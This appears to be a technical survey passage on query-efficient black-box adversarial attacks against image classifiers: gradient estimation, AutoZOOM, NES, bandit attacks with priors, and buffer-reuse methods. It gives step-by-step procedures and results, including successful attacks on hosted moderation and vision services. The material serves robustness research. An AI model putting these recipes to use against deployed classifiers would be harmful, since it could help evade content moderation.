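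### Grouping pixels and using principal components

*Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2018) also uses two-sided differences, but it estimates the slope for every pixel value and puts the result into the fast gradient sign method. This white-box attack moves every pixel value by the full ε according to the sign of its slope, and an iterative version takes several smaller steps. The attack doesn't try to shrink the change afterwards, so a single gradient estimate can be enough.

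One gradient estimate takes 1,568 queries on MNIST and 6,144 on CIFAR-10. With the margin loss, a one-step attack fooled an MNIST network on 92.9% of images at ε = 0.3 and a CIFAR-10 network on 86.0% at ε = 8 brightness levels out of 255. The iterative attack reached 100% on both with the margin loss, but 75.0% on MNIST and 62.0% on CIFAR-10 with the cross-entropy loss. On MNIST, the margin loss worked about equally well for any probe size μ between 0.01 and 0.0001, while the cross-entropy loss worked best at μ = 1, the whole range from black to white. A likely reason is that the network gives the true class a probability so close to 1 that a small probe hardly changes that probability.

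To save queries, Bhagoji and colleagues divided the input values at random into groups of k and moved each group together. If v is 1 for the values in a group and 0 elsewhere, the estimate for every value in the group is

[L(x + μv) − L(x − μv)] / (2μk)

which is the average slope of the group. An estimate then takes about 2d/k queries, so groups of eight would reduce the 6,144 queries on CIFAR-10 to 768. The method loses the differences within each group. If a group contains the first two values of the toy gradient (0.20, −0.001, 0.05), both receive the estimate 0.0995 and the second gets the wrong sign. Grouping at random also does not beat the √(q/d) rule of the previous section. The groups are perpendicular directions, so unless the slopes lean towards one sign overall, the expected cosine with the true gradient is still about 1/√k, or 0.35 for groups of eight.

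Their other method probes along principal components, the directions in which a collection of images varies most. The attacker estimates the slope along each of the top k components with two queries, then sums the components, weighting each by its slope. This requires a set of images resembling the classifier's training data. It also assumes that the gradient lies mostly in these directions, which may not hold because principal components are chosen to reconstruct images, not gradients. *QEBA* later addressed this problem by computing the components from the gradients of reference models, which the attacker must then have.

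With these reductions, one-step untargeted attacks succeeded on close to 90% of images with 200 to 800 queries, and iterative attacks, both targeted and untargeted, succeeded on nearly 100% with about 8,000 queries. Bhagoji and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's hosted image-moderation models, using about 200 queries per image, and succeeded on 95.2% of the images they had selected.

They put ZOO's query count at about 1.5 million per image on MNIST and 510,000 on CIFAR-10, 192 and 67 times their own. Much of that gap comes from the different goals. ZOO searched for the smallest change and repeated the search for several values of c, and Chen and colleagues did not use any of its query-saving techniques on small images.

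### AutoZOOM

*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018), which shares four of ZOO's five authors, keeps ZOO's objective and Adam but replaces the coordinate-wise differences with a one-sided difference along a random direction, as in Gaussian smoothing. Until it finds an adversarial example, it uses one direction per update, so each iteration takes 2 queries instead of ZOO's 256. After that, it can average several directions per update to make the perturbation smaller, though averaging more than four helps little.

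Tu and colleagues support the design with a bound on the estimate's squared error that holds for non-convex losses. For one direction in a high-dimensional space, the bound is about four times the squared length of the gradient, whereas the squared error of a zero estimate equals that squared length. The theorem therefore does not show that the estimate is useful, and the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

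AutoZOOM can enlarge a small perturbation either with the interpolation that ZOO uses or with half of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image to a short code and rebuild it. The rebuilding half turns 32 × 32 × 3 numbers into a full-sized perturbation. The attacker trains the autoencoder beforehand without querying the target model. Tu and colleagues hoped that it would produce perturbations shaped like objects, since successful perturbations often resemble the target class.

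The comparison used attacks on Inception v3, with 50 ImageNet images and random target classes. The last column gives the ℓ2 distortion per pixel at the first success, in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries to first success | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, interpolation | 76% | 2,226,405 | 4.3 |
| ZOO, autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 | 17.2 |
| AutoZOOM, interpolation | 100% | 14,229 | 12.6 |
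| AutoZOOM, autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 | 13.6 |

Random directions account for nearly all of the saving, reducing queries by a factor of 156 with the same interpolation. The autoencoder saved a further 5%. All four attacks searched a fixed space of 3,072 dimensions, so ZOO could not gradually enlarge its search space, which the bagel attack needed to succeed. Its 76% success rate may therefore understate the full method.

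The factor of 156 is surprising, because an attacker learns no more about the gradient from a random direction than from a random pixel. Step size probably explains much of it. Tu and colleagues gave every attack the same initial η of 0.002. With 256 queries, ZOO moves 128 of the 3,072 values by about η each, while AutoZOOM makes 128 updates that each move all 3,072. If the slopes are equal in size, a first-order calculation gives AutoZOOM √3,072 ≈ 55 times as much progress for the same queries. Most of AutoZOOM's movement is noise, which lengthens the perturbation, and its first adversarial examples had about three times the distortion of ZOO's. ZOO might have narrowed the gap with a larger η.

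Tu and colleagues also counted the queries needed to reach the same distortion. For targeted attacks, the saving was again over 99%, but the threshold was 20 × 10⁻⁵, nearly five times ZOO's average distortion at first success, so the experiment hardly tested whether AutoZOOM could match ZOO's quality. Their untargeted experiment is more convincing because it used a stricter threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁵. ZOO needed 334,902 queries on average, 72 times the 4,639 that AutoZOOM needed with interpolation.

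The autoencoder helped most on CIFAR-10, where it reduced AutoZOOM's mean from 624 queries to 259 at the best setting of the starting weight. However, the attacker needs suitable images to train it, which the query counts don't reflect. For ImageNet, Tu and colleagues trained it on about 9,000 images from the same ten classes that supplied the attacked pictures and the target labels, and a real attacker might not be able to get such images. They recommended interpolation for practical robustness tests because it needs no training and performs almost as well.

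Searching a smaller space mattered far more than the method used to scale the result back up to image size. When Tu and colleagues let AutoZOOM search all 268,203 dimensions, it did not succeed on ImageNet within 200,000 queries. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the full space is already small, reducing it saved only 35 to 40% of the queries.

Their MNIST results also show how much a query count depends on what the experimenter counts. At its best setting, in a space a quarter of the full size, ZOO took a mean of 13,325 queries to first succeed. Bhagoji and colleagues had counted 1.5 million queries for the same attack.

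## Natural evolution strategies under limited queries, 2018

AutoZOOM took its random directions from optimisation theory. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues had already derived nearly the same gradient estimate from evolutionary search in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017). They used it in projected gradient descent with a fixed ℓ∞ limit on the perturbation, whereas ZOO and AutoZOOM look for the smallest ℓ2 change. The group's 2018 paper on limited queries and information replaced the 2017 paper and added harder settings.

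### From evolutionary search to a gradient

An evolution strategy keeps a probability distribution over candidate solutions. It draws samples, scores each one, and shifts the distribution towards the samples that scored well. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2014) describe a family of such methods, natural evolution strategies (NES), that choose the shift by following a gradient. In an attack, the distribution is a cloud of images centred on the current image x, with density π(z | x), and the average loss over the cloud is

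J(x) = ∫ L(z) π(z | x) dz

The attacker wants the gradient of J with respect to the centre x. Only π depends on x, so only π needs differentiating. Writing ∇π as π · ∇log π, which *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) calls the "log-likelihood trick", gives

∇J(x) = ∫ L(z) ∇log π(z | x) π(z | x) dz = E[L(z) ∇log π(z | x)]

The loss now enters only as a value, which a query supplies, and the remaining derivative is that of a density the attacker chose. For a Gaussian cloud z = x + μu, ∇log π equals u/μ, so

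∇J(x) = E[L(x + μu) · u] / μ

This is the formula that Gaussian smoothing gave earlier, and J is the smoothed loss L_μ.

The attack leaves out most of what distinguishes NES from other evolution strategies. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the search distribution responds to a change in its parameters. It also adjusts the raw scores to make the search more stable. The full method learns the distribution's shape as well as its centre, which for an Inception v3 image would require a covariance matrix with about 36 billion distinct entries. The attack uses a round distribution of fixed width μ, so the Fisher correction would only multiply the gradient by μ². This makes no difference to an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient.

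The fixed width also avoids an instability in the plain method, whose updates to the centre grow like 1/μ as the cloud narrows (Gleeson, Langlois and Saunders, 2018, *Variational Optimization*). A sign step has the same size whatever μ is.

### Antithetic sampling

The estimate L(x + μu) · u / μ needs something to cancel the large constant part of the loss, as noted earlier. Ilyas and colleagues use antithetic sampling, in which every direction u comes with its mirror image −u. Take the toy gradient (0.20, −0.001, 0.05) again, with a loss of 2 at x, μ = 0.001 and u = (0.5, −1.2, 0.8). To first order, the two samples contribute

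(1000.07, −2400.17, 1600.11) and (−999.93, 2399.83, −1599.89)

and their average is (0.071, −0.169, 0.113), which is u times the slope along u. For q directions, the estimate becomes

ĝ = (1 / 2qμ) · Σᵢ uᵢ [L(x + μuᵢ) − L(x − μuᵢ)]

This is the two-sided difference along random directions. One-sided differences would cover nearly twice as many directions with the same number of queries, but curvature would add more noise to the estimate. Ilyas and colleagues justify the two-sided form, called antithetic sampling, by its performance in earlier work on NES, and they don't test one-sided differences.

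The paper also gives a bound showing that a modest number of random directions preserves the gradient's length, regardless of the number of dimensions. The bound applies to the list of measured slopes and doesn't establish how closely the estimate points along the gradient. An attacker who uses only the signs of the estimate does not need the gradient's length.

### The attack step by step

For a targeted attack, the loss is L = −log p_t, where p_t is the probability of the target class. The settings for Inception v3 were μ = 0.001, 50 samples per estimate, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.05. Each iteration goes as follows:

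1. Draw 25 Gaussian directions and query the classifier at x + μu and x − μu for each, which takes 50 queries.
2. Multiply each difference in loss by its direction and average the results to get ĝ.
3. Move every colour value by 0.01 against the sign of its entry in ĝ.
4. Clip each value to within 0.05 of its original, and then to between 0 and 1.
5. Stop if the classifier now gives the target label. Otherwise start again from the new image.

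A single step is very inaccurate. If all entries of the gradient have the same size, an estimate from 25 directions gets about 50.4% of the signs right, so a pixel value moves by 0.01 at each step but only 0.00008 in the useful direction on average. Clipping cancels some of this progress, because the random part of the movement carries a typical value to the edge of its allowed range in about 25 steps. If the gradient stayed constant and each step used only its own estimate, the values would settle at an average displacement of 0.0015 in the useful direction, or 3% of ε.

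Ilyas and colleagues add momentum, which replaces each new estimate with a running average of recent ones. If the gradient hardly changes over those steps, an average that keeps 90% of its old value at each step has random errors as small as those of an estimate made with 19 times as many directions. The expected cosine then rises from 0.0097 to about 0.042.

### Results on Inception v3

Ilyas and colleagues attacked 1,000 random ImageNet images, each with a random target class, and allowed up to a million queries per image. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of them with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps of 50 queries each. At the Clarifai price quoted earlier, with the first 2,500 queries free, a median attack would cost about $22. Fewer than half of the attacks would have succeeded within 10,000 queries, which later became the usual budget for untargeted attacks.

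The 2017 version reports the same success rate and a mean of 24,780 queries, so a minority of images must have taken far more than the median. On CIFAR-10 the mean was 4,910. In the same version, Ilyas and colleagues looked for perturbations that still work after rotations of up to 30 degrees by maximising the target class's average log-probability over random rotations. This took an average of 3.78 million queries per image over ten images, at the looser limit of ε = 0.1.

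Untargeted attacks need fewer queries than targeted ones. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues retuned the NES attack for a limit of 10,000 queries. The ℓ∞ version worked best with 100 samples per step and failed on 22.2% of the images. The ℓ2 version used 10 samples and steps of length 0.3, averaged 2,938 queries and failed on 34.4%. Under either norm, the first-order gain from a step with q samples grows like √q, while the number of queries grows like q. Many rough steps therefore work better than a few accurate ones, until the accumulated noise uses up the allowed perturbation.

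Ilyas and colleagues contrast their targeted results with those of a transfer attack on Clarifai that used an ensemble of surrogate models. The transfer attack needed no queries to the target model, but only 18% of its targeted examples worked.

### When the service returns only the top scores

The partial-information attack of Ilyas and colleagues starts from a photograph of the target class, whose score is visible, and gradually brings it close to the original picture.

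The attack first clips the photograph to within ε₀ = 0.5 of the original, so a value of 0.9 becomes 0.7 where the original has 0.2. Each round then estimates the gradient of the target's score with NES, takes a step to raise the score, and clips the result to a slightly smaller box around the original. If the target drops out of the top k, the attack tries a shorter step. If the shortest allowed step fails, it goes back to the wider box and halves the amount by which it shrinks the box. The attack ends when the box has shrunk to ε = 0.05 and the classifier ranks the target first.

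Clipping towards the original usually lowers the target's score, so raising that score lets the attack shrink the box further. The hardest case is k = 1, where the target has to remain the top label throughout. In this case the attack succeeded on 93.6% of 1,000 images with a median of 49,624 queries, about 4.3 times as many as with full scores. Many of those queries are due to the schedule, because the box shrinks by 0.001 per round at first. Getting from 0.5 to 0.05 therefore takes at least 450 rounds, or 22,500 queries for the gradient estimates alone. For k = 10, the 2017 version reports 95.5% success and a mean of 104,342 queries, which can't be compared with the later median.

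Ilyas and colleagues then attacked Google Cloud Vision, the service with partial scores described in the first section, without knowing its full list of classes. They started from a photograph of a dog and required the final image to be within ε = 0.1 of a picture of skiers. The final image looked like the skiers, but the service's top label was "dog" with 91%. The labels "skiing" and "ski" from the original picture no longer appeared, though some labels still fit the scene, such as "snow" (84%), "Arctic" and "winter". The test covers one picture, and they give no query count.

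An untargeted test in the 2017 version used a picture of a rifle. The loss was the highest score of any label similar in meaning to "gun", so a switch from "firearm" to "weapon" did not count as a success. The original label disappeared from the list, again at ε = 0.1.

For services that return ranked labels without scores, Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing score with the target label's average rank over 50 randomly perturbed copies of the image. This label-only attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

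### Dense directions against single coordinates

Ilyas and colleagues call their method "2-3 orders of magnitude more query-efficient" than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO. They also say that they make no direct comparison, because ZOO minimises an ℓ2 length and runs for a fixed number of iterations. The published figures for targeted attacks on Inception v3 allow two rough ones:

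| ZOO | NES | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3.90 million queries to first success, one hard image | 11,550, median over 1,000 images | about 340 |
| 2.23 million, mean over the 76% of 50 images it solved | 24,780, mean over 1,000 images | about 90 |

Tu and colleagues measured the ZOO figure in the second row. Both ratios are consistent with a gain of about two orders of magnitude, and neither is close to three. They reflect differences in the task as well as the effect of the search directions.

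Suppose, as a simple case, that every entry of the gradient has size a, with varying signs. The best ℓ∞ step of size η moves all d values in the right direction and lowers the loss, to first order, by ηad. An attacker who probes q single coordinates learns their signs exactly. Moving those values by η lowers the loss by ηaq, or q/d of what the best step achieves. Moving the other values at random adds nothing on average.

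An attacker who probes q dense random directions gets a rough estimate of every slope. Each estimate is the true slope, ±a, plus an error from all the other slopes. That error is approximately normal, with a standard deviation equal to the gradient's length divided by √q, or a√d/√q. The slope is therefore √(q/d) standard deviations away from zero, and the estimate has the right sign with probability Φ(√(q/d)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For small t, Φ(t) is about 1/2 + t/√(2π). The step's share of the best gain is the fraction of right signs minus the fraction of wrong ones:

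2Φ(√(q/d)) − 1 ≈ √(2/π) · √(q/d)

For q = 100 and d = 268,203, this is 1.5%, compared with 0.04% for single coordinates. Both attackers make 200 queries, and their estimates have the same expected cosine with the gradient, √(q/d). The results differ because an ℓ∞ limit lets every value move by the same amount. The coordinate attacker changes only 100 values, while the dense attacker changes all 268,203, slightly more than half of them in the right direction.

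An ℓ2 step has no such separate allowances. A step of length η along a unit vector lowers the loss by η times the gradient's length times the cosine between the two, so its share of the best gain is simply the cosine. That is √(q/d) for both kinds of probe, and the advantage of dense directions vanishes:

| Directions q | ℓ∞ step, dense | ℓ∞ step, coordinates | ℓ2 step, either |
|---|---|---|---|
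| 25 | 0.77% | 0.009% | 0.97% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 0.04% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 0.37% | 6.1% |
| 5,000 | 10.9% | 1.9% | 13.7% |

Dense directions do worst under ℓ∞ when the gradient's entries are equal in magnitude. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the dense share rises to √(q/d), while randomly chosen coordinates still get q/d on average. A coordinate attacker could do better if a few large entries dominated the gradient and it could find them, as ZOO's importance sampling tries to do. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues looked for such concentration in the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images, using pixels, wavelets and principal components as coordinates, and found no significant sparsity in any of them.

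The advantage of dense directions under ℓ∞ shrinks as q grows, so its size over a whole attack depends on how long old measurements stay useful. If the gradient changed so fast that every NES step had to start afresh with 25 directions, dense directions would be about 83 times better than coordinates per step. If the gradient stayed constant, the 5,775 directions of a median attack would act as one estimate and achieve 11.7% of the best gain, against 2.2% for the same number of coordinates, a factor of about 5. ZOO also searched smaller spaces, which narrows the gap further. With 128 probes in 3,072 dimensions, the factor for one step is about 4. For gradients with entries of similar size, the choice of directions under an ℓ∞ limit therefore explains only part of a hundredfold saving.

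### What the difference in task contributes

The rest of the difference must come from the step sizes and the attack tasks. Chen and colleagues had chosen the bagel and the grand piano as a hard case, while NES was tested on random images and random targets. ZOO's final change to the bagel had an ℓ2 length of 3.43. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 allows a length of up to 25.9, more than seven times as much, and a sign step easily uses a large part of that because it moves every value.

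AutoZOOM's failure in the full space suggests that these differences matter a great deal. Like NES, it probed dense random directions in the same number of dimensions, but it failed with 200,000 queries, whereas NES usually succeeded within about 12,000. AutoZOOM had to keep its perturbation's ℓ2 length small, took steps about a fifth the size of NES's and used one direction at a time, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these.

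The closest thing to a controlled comparison is still the 156-fold reduction in queries that Tu and colleagues measured with the same objective, search space and optimiser. Their objective penalised ℓ2 length, and the calculation above predicts no advantage under that penalty if both attacks take steps of equal length. AutoZOOM took longer steps because it updated every value at once, and Adam moves each value it updates by a similar distance, much as a sign step does.

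## Bandit attacks with gradient priors, 2018 to 2019

The NES attack samples its probes without assuming anything about the gradient's direction, and apart from momentum it carries nothing over from one estimate to the next. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues argued that this simple method is already close to the best possible for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient. Attackers usually have some prior knowledge, though, and the paper identifies two kinds and builds an attack around them.

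### Gradient estimation as a regression problem

As before, each small probe along a direction u measures u · g, where g is the true gradient. If the rows of a matrix A hold the q probed directions and y lists the q measured slopes, the measurements form a system of linear equations:

Ag = y

With 100 directions on Inception v3, this gives 100 equations for 268,203 unknowns, so infinitely many gradients fit the data. Ilyas and colleagues want the unit vector with the largest expected inner product with g. The usual least-squares answer to an underdetermined system is its shortest solution, and the NES estimate has almost the same formula:

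ĝ_LS = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

ĝ_NES = Aᵀy

The formulas differ only in the factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹. The matrix AAᵀ contains the inner products between the probes, and its inverse corrects for overlap among them. Suppose the attacker probes the toy gradient (0.20, −0.001, 0.05) along (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) and measures 0.249 and 0.149. The probes have the same first two entries, so a plain average counts that shared part twice and gives (0.199, 0.199, 0.050), whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.714. Least squares gives (0.0995, 0.0995, 0.050), with a cosine of 0.724.

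Random directions in 268,203 dimensions hardly overlap, so AAᵀ is nearly the identity matrix and the correction does almost nothing. The paper's first theorem puts this as a bound. With probability at least 1 − p,

⟨ĝ_LS, g⟩ − ⟨ĝ_NES, g⟩ ≤ O(√((q/d) · log³(q/p))) · ‖g‖²

The bound goes to zero as q/d does, but it is loose at realistic sizes. For d = 300,000 and q = 100, Ilyas and colleagues calculate a bound of 1.25‖g‖² and call the result non-vacuous. However, the difference can never exceed ‖g‖², because ⟨ĝ_LS, g⟩ is the squared length of a projection of g and ⟨ĝ_NES, g⟩ is never negative. The expected squared cosines given earlier are better evidence that the two estimators are close. Perpendicular directions have no overlap to correct, and at these sizes their expected squared cosine is only 0.03% higher than that of independent directions.

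Least squares has the lowest variance of all unbiased estimators if the measurements determine the gradient and their errors are independent and Gaussian with equal variance. When q is far smaller than d, the shortest solution has the lowest variance among estimators that reproduce the measurements exactly, according to a 1994 result by Ron Meir. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) shows that, given q measured slopes, the best estimate of the gradient's direction is the gradient's projection onto the space that the probes span.

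These results assume that the attacker knows nothing about g beyond the measurements. If all directions are equally likely beforehand, the part of g outside the probed space is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so the best guess for it is zero. If the attacker has a prior that makes some directions more likely than others, they can make a better guess and choose better probes.

### The time prior and the tiling prior

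Even a weak prior can help, because an attack can succeed with an inaccurate gradient estimate. In the one-step test described earlier, setting 20% of the gradient signs correctly fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images.

The first prior is that the gradient changes slowly during an attack, so the gradient at one step helps predict the next. Ilyas and colleagues ran NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and computed the true gradient at every step. Successive gradients typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. They were still correlated when the steps had an ℓ2 length of 4.0, which is about as far as many attacks are allowed to move the image in total.

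The second prior is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, just as they tend to have similar colours. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues divided the gradients of 5,000 images into square tiles and replaced the slopes in each tile with their average, separately for each colour channel. The tiled gradient kept a relatively high cosine with the original even when the tiles were large. For example, if a tile of four pixels has slopes of 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.05, replacing each slope with the average of 0.20 gives a cosine of 0.91 with the original. If the signs were random, the expected cosine would be about 0.5, so grouping pixels at random gains nothing.

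The attacker can now search for one slope per tile. The attack uses tiles of 6 × 6 pixels, which reduces the 268,203 dimensions of an Inception v3 image to about 7,500. The cosine that Ilyas and colleagues measured is the quantity called s earlier. By the rule given there, searching over these tiles works better than searching the full space whenever s exceeds 1/6, or about 0.17.

### The bandit attack step by step

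In bandit optimisation, a player chooses an action in each round and learns only the loss from that action. The loss function may change between rounds, so the player keeps a running record of what earlier rounds showed, called the latent vector. Ilyas and colleagues treat the current gradient estimate as the action and the negative of its inner product with the true gradient as the loss. This framework suits an attack well because the gradient changes as the attack alters the image.

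The steps below are for the ℓ2 norm and use the margin loss, which the attacker lowers. The latent vector v is the current guess at the gradient and starts at zero. Besides the probe size μ and the image step η, the attack has an exploration size δ and a learning rate α for v.

1. Draw a random Gaussian direction u with a length of about 1.
2. Form two trial guesses, v + δu and v − δu.
3. Query the classifier at x + μ(v + δu) and at x + μ(v − δu).
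4. Compute Δ = u · [L(x + μ(v + δu)) − L(x + μ(v − δu))] / (μδ).
5. Update the guess: v ← v + αΔ.
6. Move the image: x ← Π(x − η · v/‖v‖₂). Stop if the label has changed.

With the tiling prior, v has one entry per tile and colour channel, and the attack enlarges it to full size before adding it to the image. The published pseudocode has a sign error, because it estimates the gradient of a loss that the attacker wants to reduce, then adds that gradient instead of subtracting it.

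To first order, v cancels in step 4, leaving Δ ≈ 2(u · g)u, which is twice an NES estimate from a single direction. The latent vector is therefore a running sum of very rough NES estimates, and the time prior amounts to keeping all of them. The attack updates the image after every two queries, while the tuned NES attack updates it after every 100 queries for ℓ∞ and every 10 for ℓ2.

The formula for the bandit loss divides each trial guess by its length, but the pseudocode omits this step. With the division, only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the current guess v affects the measurement, so each round corrects v for a part of the gradient it lacks. The corrections shrink as v grows longer, so one noisy measurement has little effect on the direction of a well-established guess.

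For the ℓ∞ norm, the attack keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1 and replaces step 5 with an exponentiated-gradient update. For each entry it computes

p = (v + 1)/2

p ← p·exp(αΔ) / [p·exp(αΔ) + (1 − p)·exp(−αΔ)]

v = 2p − 1

The value p works like the probability that the slope is positive. It starts at one half and moves towards 0 or 1 as measurements accumulate. At every step, v equals tanh(αS), where S is the sum of all the Δ values so far. With the paper's α of 100, a sum of 0.005 gives v = 0.46 and a sum of 0.03 gives v = 0.995.

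The image step then becomes x ← Π(x − η · sign(v)), with η = 0.01. Since v and S always have the same sign, the exponentiated update affects the image only by changing where the attack probes.

### Results on Inception v3

Ilyas and colleagues tuned every attack by grid search, then ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 random ImageNet images, using at most 10,000 queries per image. The table compares NES, the bandit attack with only the time prior, and the bandit attack with both priors. The mean is over the images on which each attack succeeded, and the last column covers the images on which NES succeeded.

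| Norm and attack | Mean queries | Failure rate | Queries on NES successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| ℓ∞, bandit, time prior | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 |
| ℓ∞, bandit, both priors | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 |
| ℓ2, NES | 2,938 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| ℓ2, bandit, time prior | 2,690 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| ℓ2, bandit, both priors | 1,858 | 15.5% | 999 |

Under ℓ∞, the ranking of NES and the bandit with the time prior depends on which images are counted, as described in the first section. The bandit needs 30% fewer queries than NES on the images that NES solved. It loses this lead in the first column because it also solves about half of the images on which NES failed, and those take it more queries.

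The ratios below show how many times better than NES each bandit attack did.

| Measure | ℓ∞, time prior | ℓ∞, both priors | ℓ2, time prior | ℓ2, both priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, own successes | 0.97 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 1.58 |
| Queries, NES successes | 1.43 | 2.47 | 1.21 | 2.94 |
| Failure rate | 1.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The paper's text reports some larger gains over NES than its table does. In the text, the attack with both priors fails six times less often than NES under ℓ∞ and three times less often under ℓ2, but the table gives 4.8 and 2.2. On the images NES solved, the text reports 2.5 times fewer queries under ℓ∞ and 5 times fewer under ℓ2, but the table gives 2.5 and 2.9. If every failure counts as 10,000 queries, the attack with both priors uses 2.3 times fewer queries than NES under ℓ∞ and 1.7 times fewer under ℓ2.

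Adding tiles to the time prior helped more than adding the time prior to NES did. On the images NES solved, tiling reduced queries by a further factor of 1.7 under ℓ∞ and 2.4 under ℓ2. Tiling cuts the number of dimensions by a factor of 36, but it raises the cosine only by a factor of 6s, where 6 is the square root of 36. If progress were proportional to the cosine, the measured savings would correspond to an s of about 0.3 under ℓ∞ and 0.4 under ℓ2.

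To check their explanation of why the attack works, Ilyas and colleagues also compared the latent vector with the true gradient during the attacks. The latent vector was consistently closer to the true gradient than the NES estimate was.

### Other networks

They then attacked two other ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16, with the settings they had tuned on Inception v3. The bandit attack in this comparison uses both priors.

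| Norm and network | NES: queries, failures | Bandit: queries, failures | Bandit on NES successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ResNet-50 | 1,397, 10.4% | 722, 3.4% | 594 |
| ℓ∞, VGG16 | 764, 10.5% | 370, 8.4% | 339 |
| ℓ2, ResNet-50 | 2,193, 10.1% | 993, 9.7% | 1,195 |
| ℓ2, VGG16 | 1,244, 11.6% | 594, 17.2% | 1,219 |

Under ℓ∞, the bandit attack keeps its advantage over NES on both networks. Under ℓ2 the results are mixed, although the paper describes the method as consistently better than NES. On VGG16 it failed more often than NES, and on the images where NES succeeded it needed almost as many queries. This may be because the settings were not tuned, or because a tiled attack can only make changes that are constant across each tile, apart from clipping.

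The last column also can't be a plain average over images that both attacks solved. On VGG16 under ℓ2, the bandit attack solved 82.8% of the images with a mean of 594 queries, or about 492 queries per image attacked. Both attacks must have solved at least 71.2% of the images, and a mean of 1,219 over those would come to 868 per image attacked, which is more than 492. The column therefore probably includes queries spent on failed attacks, unless the figures contain an error. If it includes them, the true advantage on jointly solved Inception v3 images is somewhat larger than the first table suggests.

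### Measuring the old direction again

The bandit attack folds each new measurement into its old guess but never checks that guess directly. Cheng and colleagues analyse an estimator that does. At each step it spends one query to measure the slope along the direction of the previous estimate, and q more to measure the slopes along fresh random directions. It then projects the gradient onto the space that all q + 1 directions span. If D is the squared cosine between the old direction and the current gradient, the expected squared cosine of the new estimate is

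D + (1 − D) · q/(d − 1)

This squared cosine is never lower than the q/d that random directions achieve, so a useless prior wastes only the extra query. A prior with a cosine of just 0.1 contributes 0.01 to the squared cosine, as much as about 2,700 random directions would on Inception v3. The formula applies to any prior direction, including the gradient of a surrogate model.

If successive gradients have a cosine of 0.9 and the gradient otherwise changes randomly at each step, the old estimate keeps 81% of its squared cosine with the true gradient, and querying q directions in d dimensions adds about q/d. The squared cosine then levels off at q/(0.19d), as if every step had used 5.3 times as many directions. The correlation that remained at much longer steps suggests that real gradients keep a common component, in which case old information would last longer than in this calculation.

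Cheng and colleagues prove that the method's convergence rate barely depends on the step size over a fairly wide range. Small steps move the image less, but they also change the gradient less, so the estimate has time to become more accurate. If a step a tenth as long turns the gradient by a tenth of the angle, the same balance gives an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is 9.7 times as large, and progress per step falls by only 3%. Their proof assumes a convex function, which a classifier's loss is not. They warn that methods restricting the search to a smaller space, as tiling does, may never reach the optimum. An attack only has to push the margin loss below zero, so this matters less.

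### Keeping the measurements themselves

Newer methods reuse old queries. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) introduces one of them, ZoAR, and shows that the Gaussian estimate is a special case of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm. REINFORCE subtracts a baseline from each reward to reduce noise. In the one-sided Gaussian estimate, the baseline is L(x), the loss at the current image.

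ZoAR keeps a buffer with the M most recent probe directions uᵢ and the losses yᵢ that they returned, and computes

ĝ = 1/(M − 1) · Σᵢ uᵢ (yᵢ − b)/μ

where b is the average of all the losses in the buffer. When new queries come in, the oldest drop out. Using the average as the baseline saves the query at x itself. It can also remove much of the curvature noise, because in many dimensions curvature often adds nearly the same amount to every probe's loss. Subtracting L(x) leaves that amount in place, while subtracting the average takes it out.

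The bandit attack compares only queries made around the same image, which avoids a problem with reusing raw losses. The loss falls during an attack, so old values are too high. If it has fallen by 0.05 since an old query and μ is 0.001, that query adds an error of about 50u to the sum, while its useful part, (u · g)u, is only about as long as u when the gradient has length 1. Raising μ to 0.5 shrinks the error to 0.1u, but such a large probe blurs the loss.

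Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, extend the idea to curvature. Their method, ZoVH, uses the same buffer to estimate the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, as

Ĥ = 1/(M − 1) · Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ (yᵢ − b)/μ²

The attack then multiplies the gradient estimate by an approximate inverse of Ĥ + λI, where I is the identity matrix and the constant λ keeps the inverse stable. This needs no further queries and shortens the step in directions where the loss curves sharply upward. The buffer takes little memory because the attacker can store the random seed for each direction instead of the direction itself.

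Both papers report how many iterations an attack on a small convolutional network trained on MNIST takes to first succeed. In the 2025 test, averaged over five runs, the standard one-sided estimate needed 2,330 iterations with one update rule. The averaged baseline lowered this to 1,240, and reusing queries lowered it further to 856. With another update rule, the numbers were 6,530, 3,260 and 1,100. ReLIZO, a rival method that also reuses queries, never succeeded within the budget.

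The 2026 test averaged ten runs with three queries per iteration:

| Method | Iterations to first success | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Standard one-sided estimate | 1,629 | 4,887 |
| ZoAR, reusing queries | 538 | 1,614 |
| ZoVH, no reuse | 536 | 1,608 |
| ZoVH, reusing queries | 403 | 1,209 |

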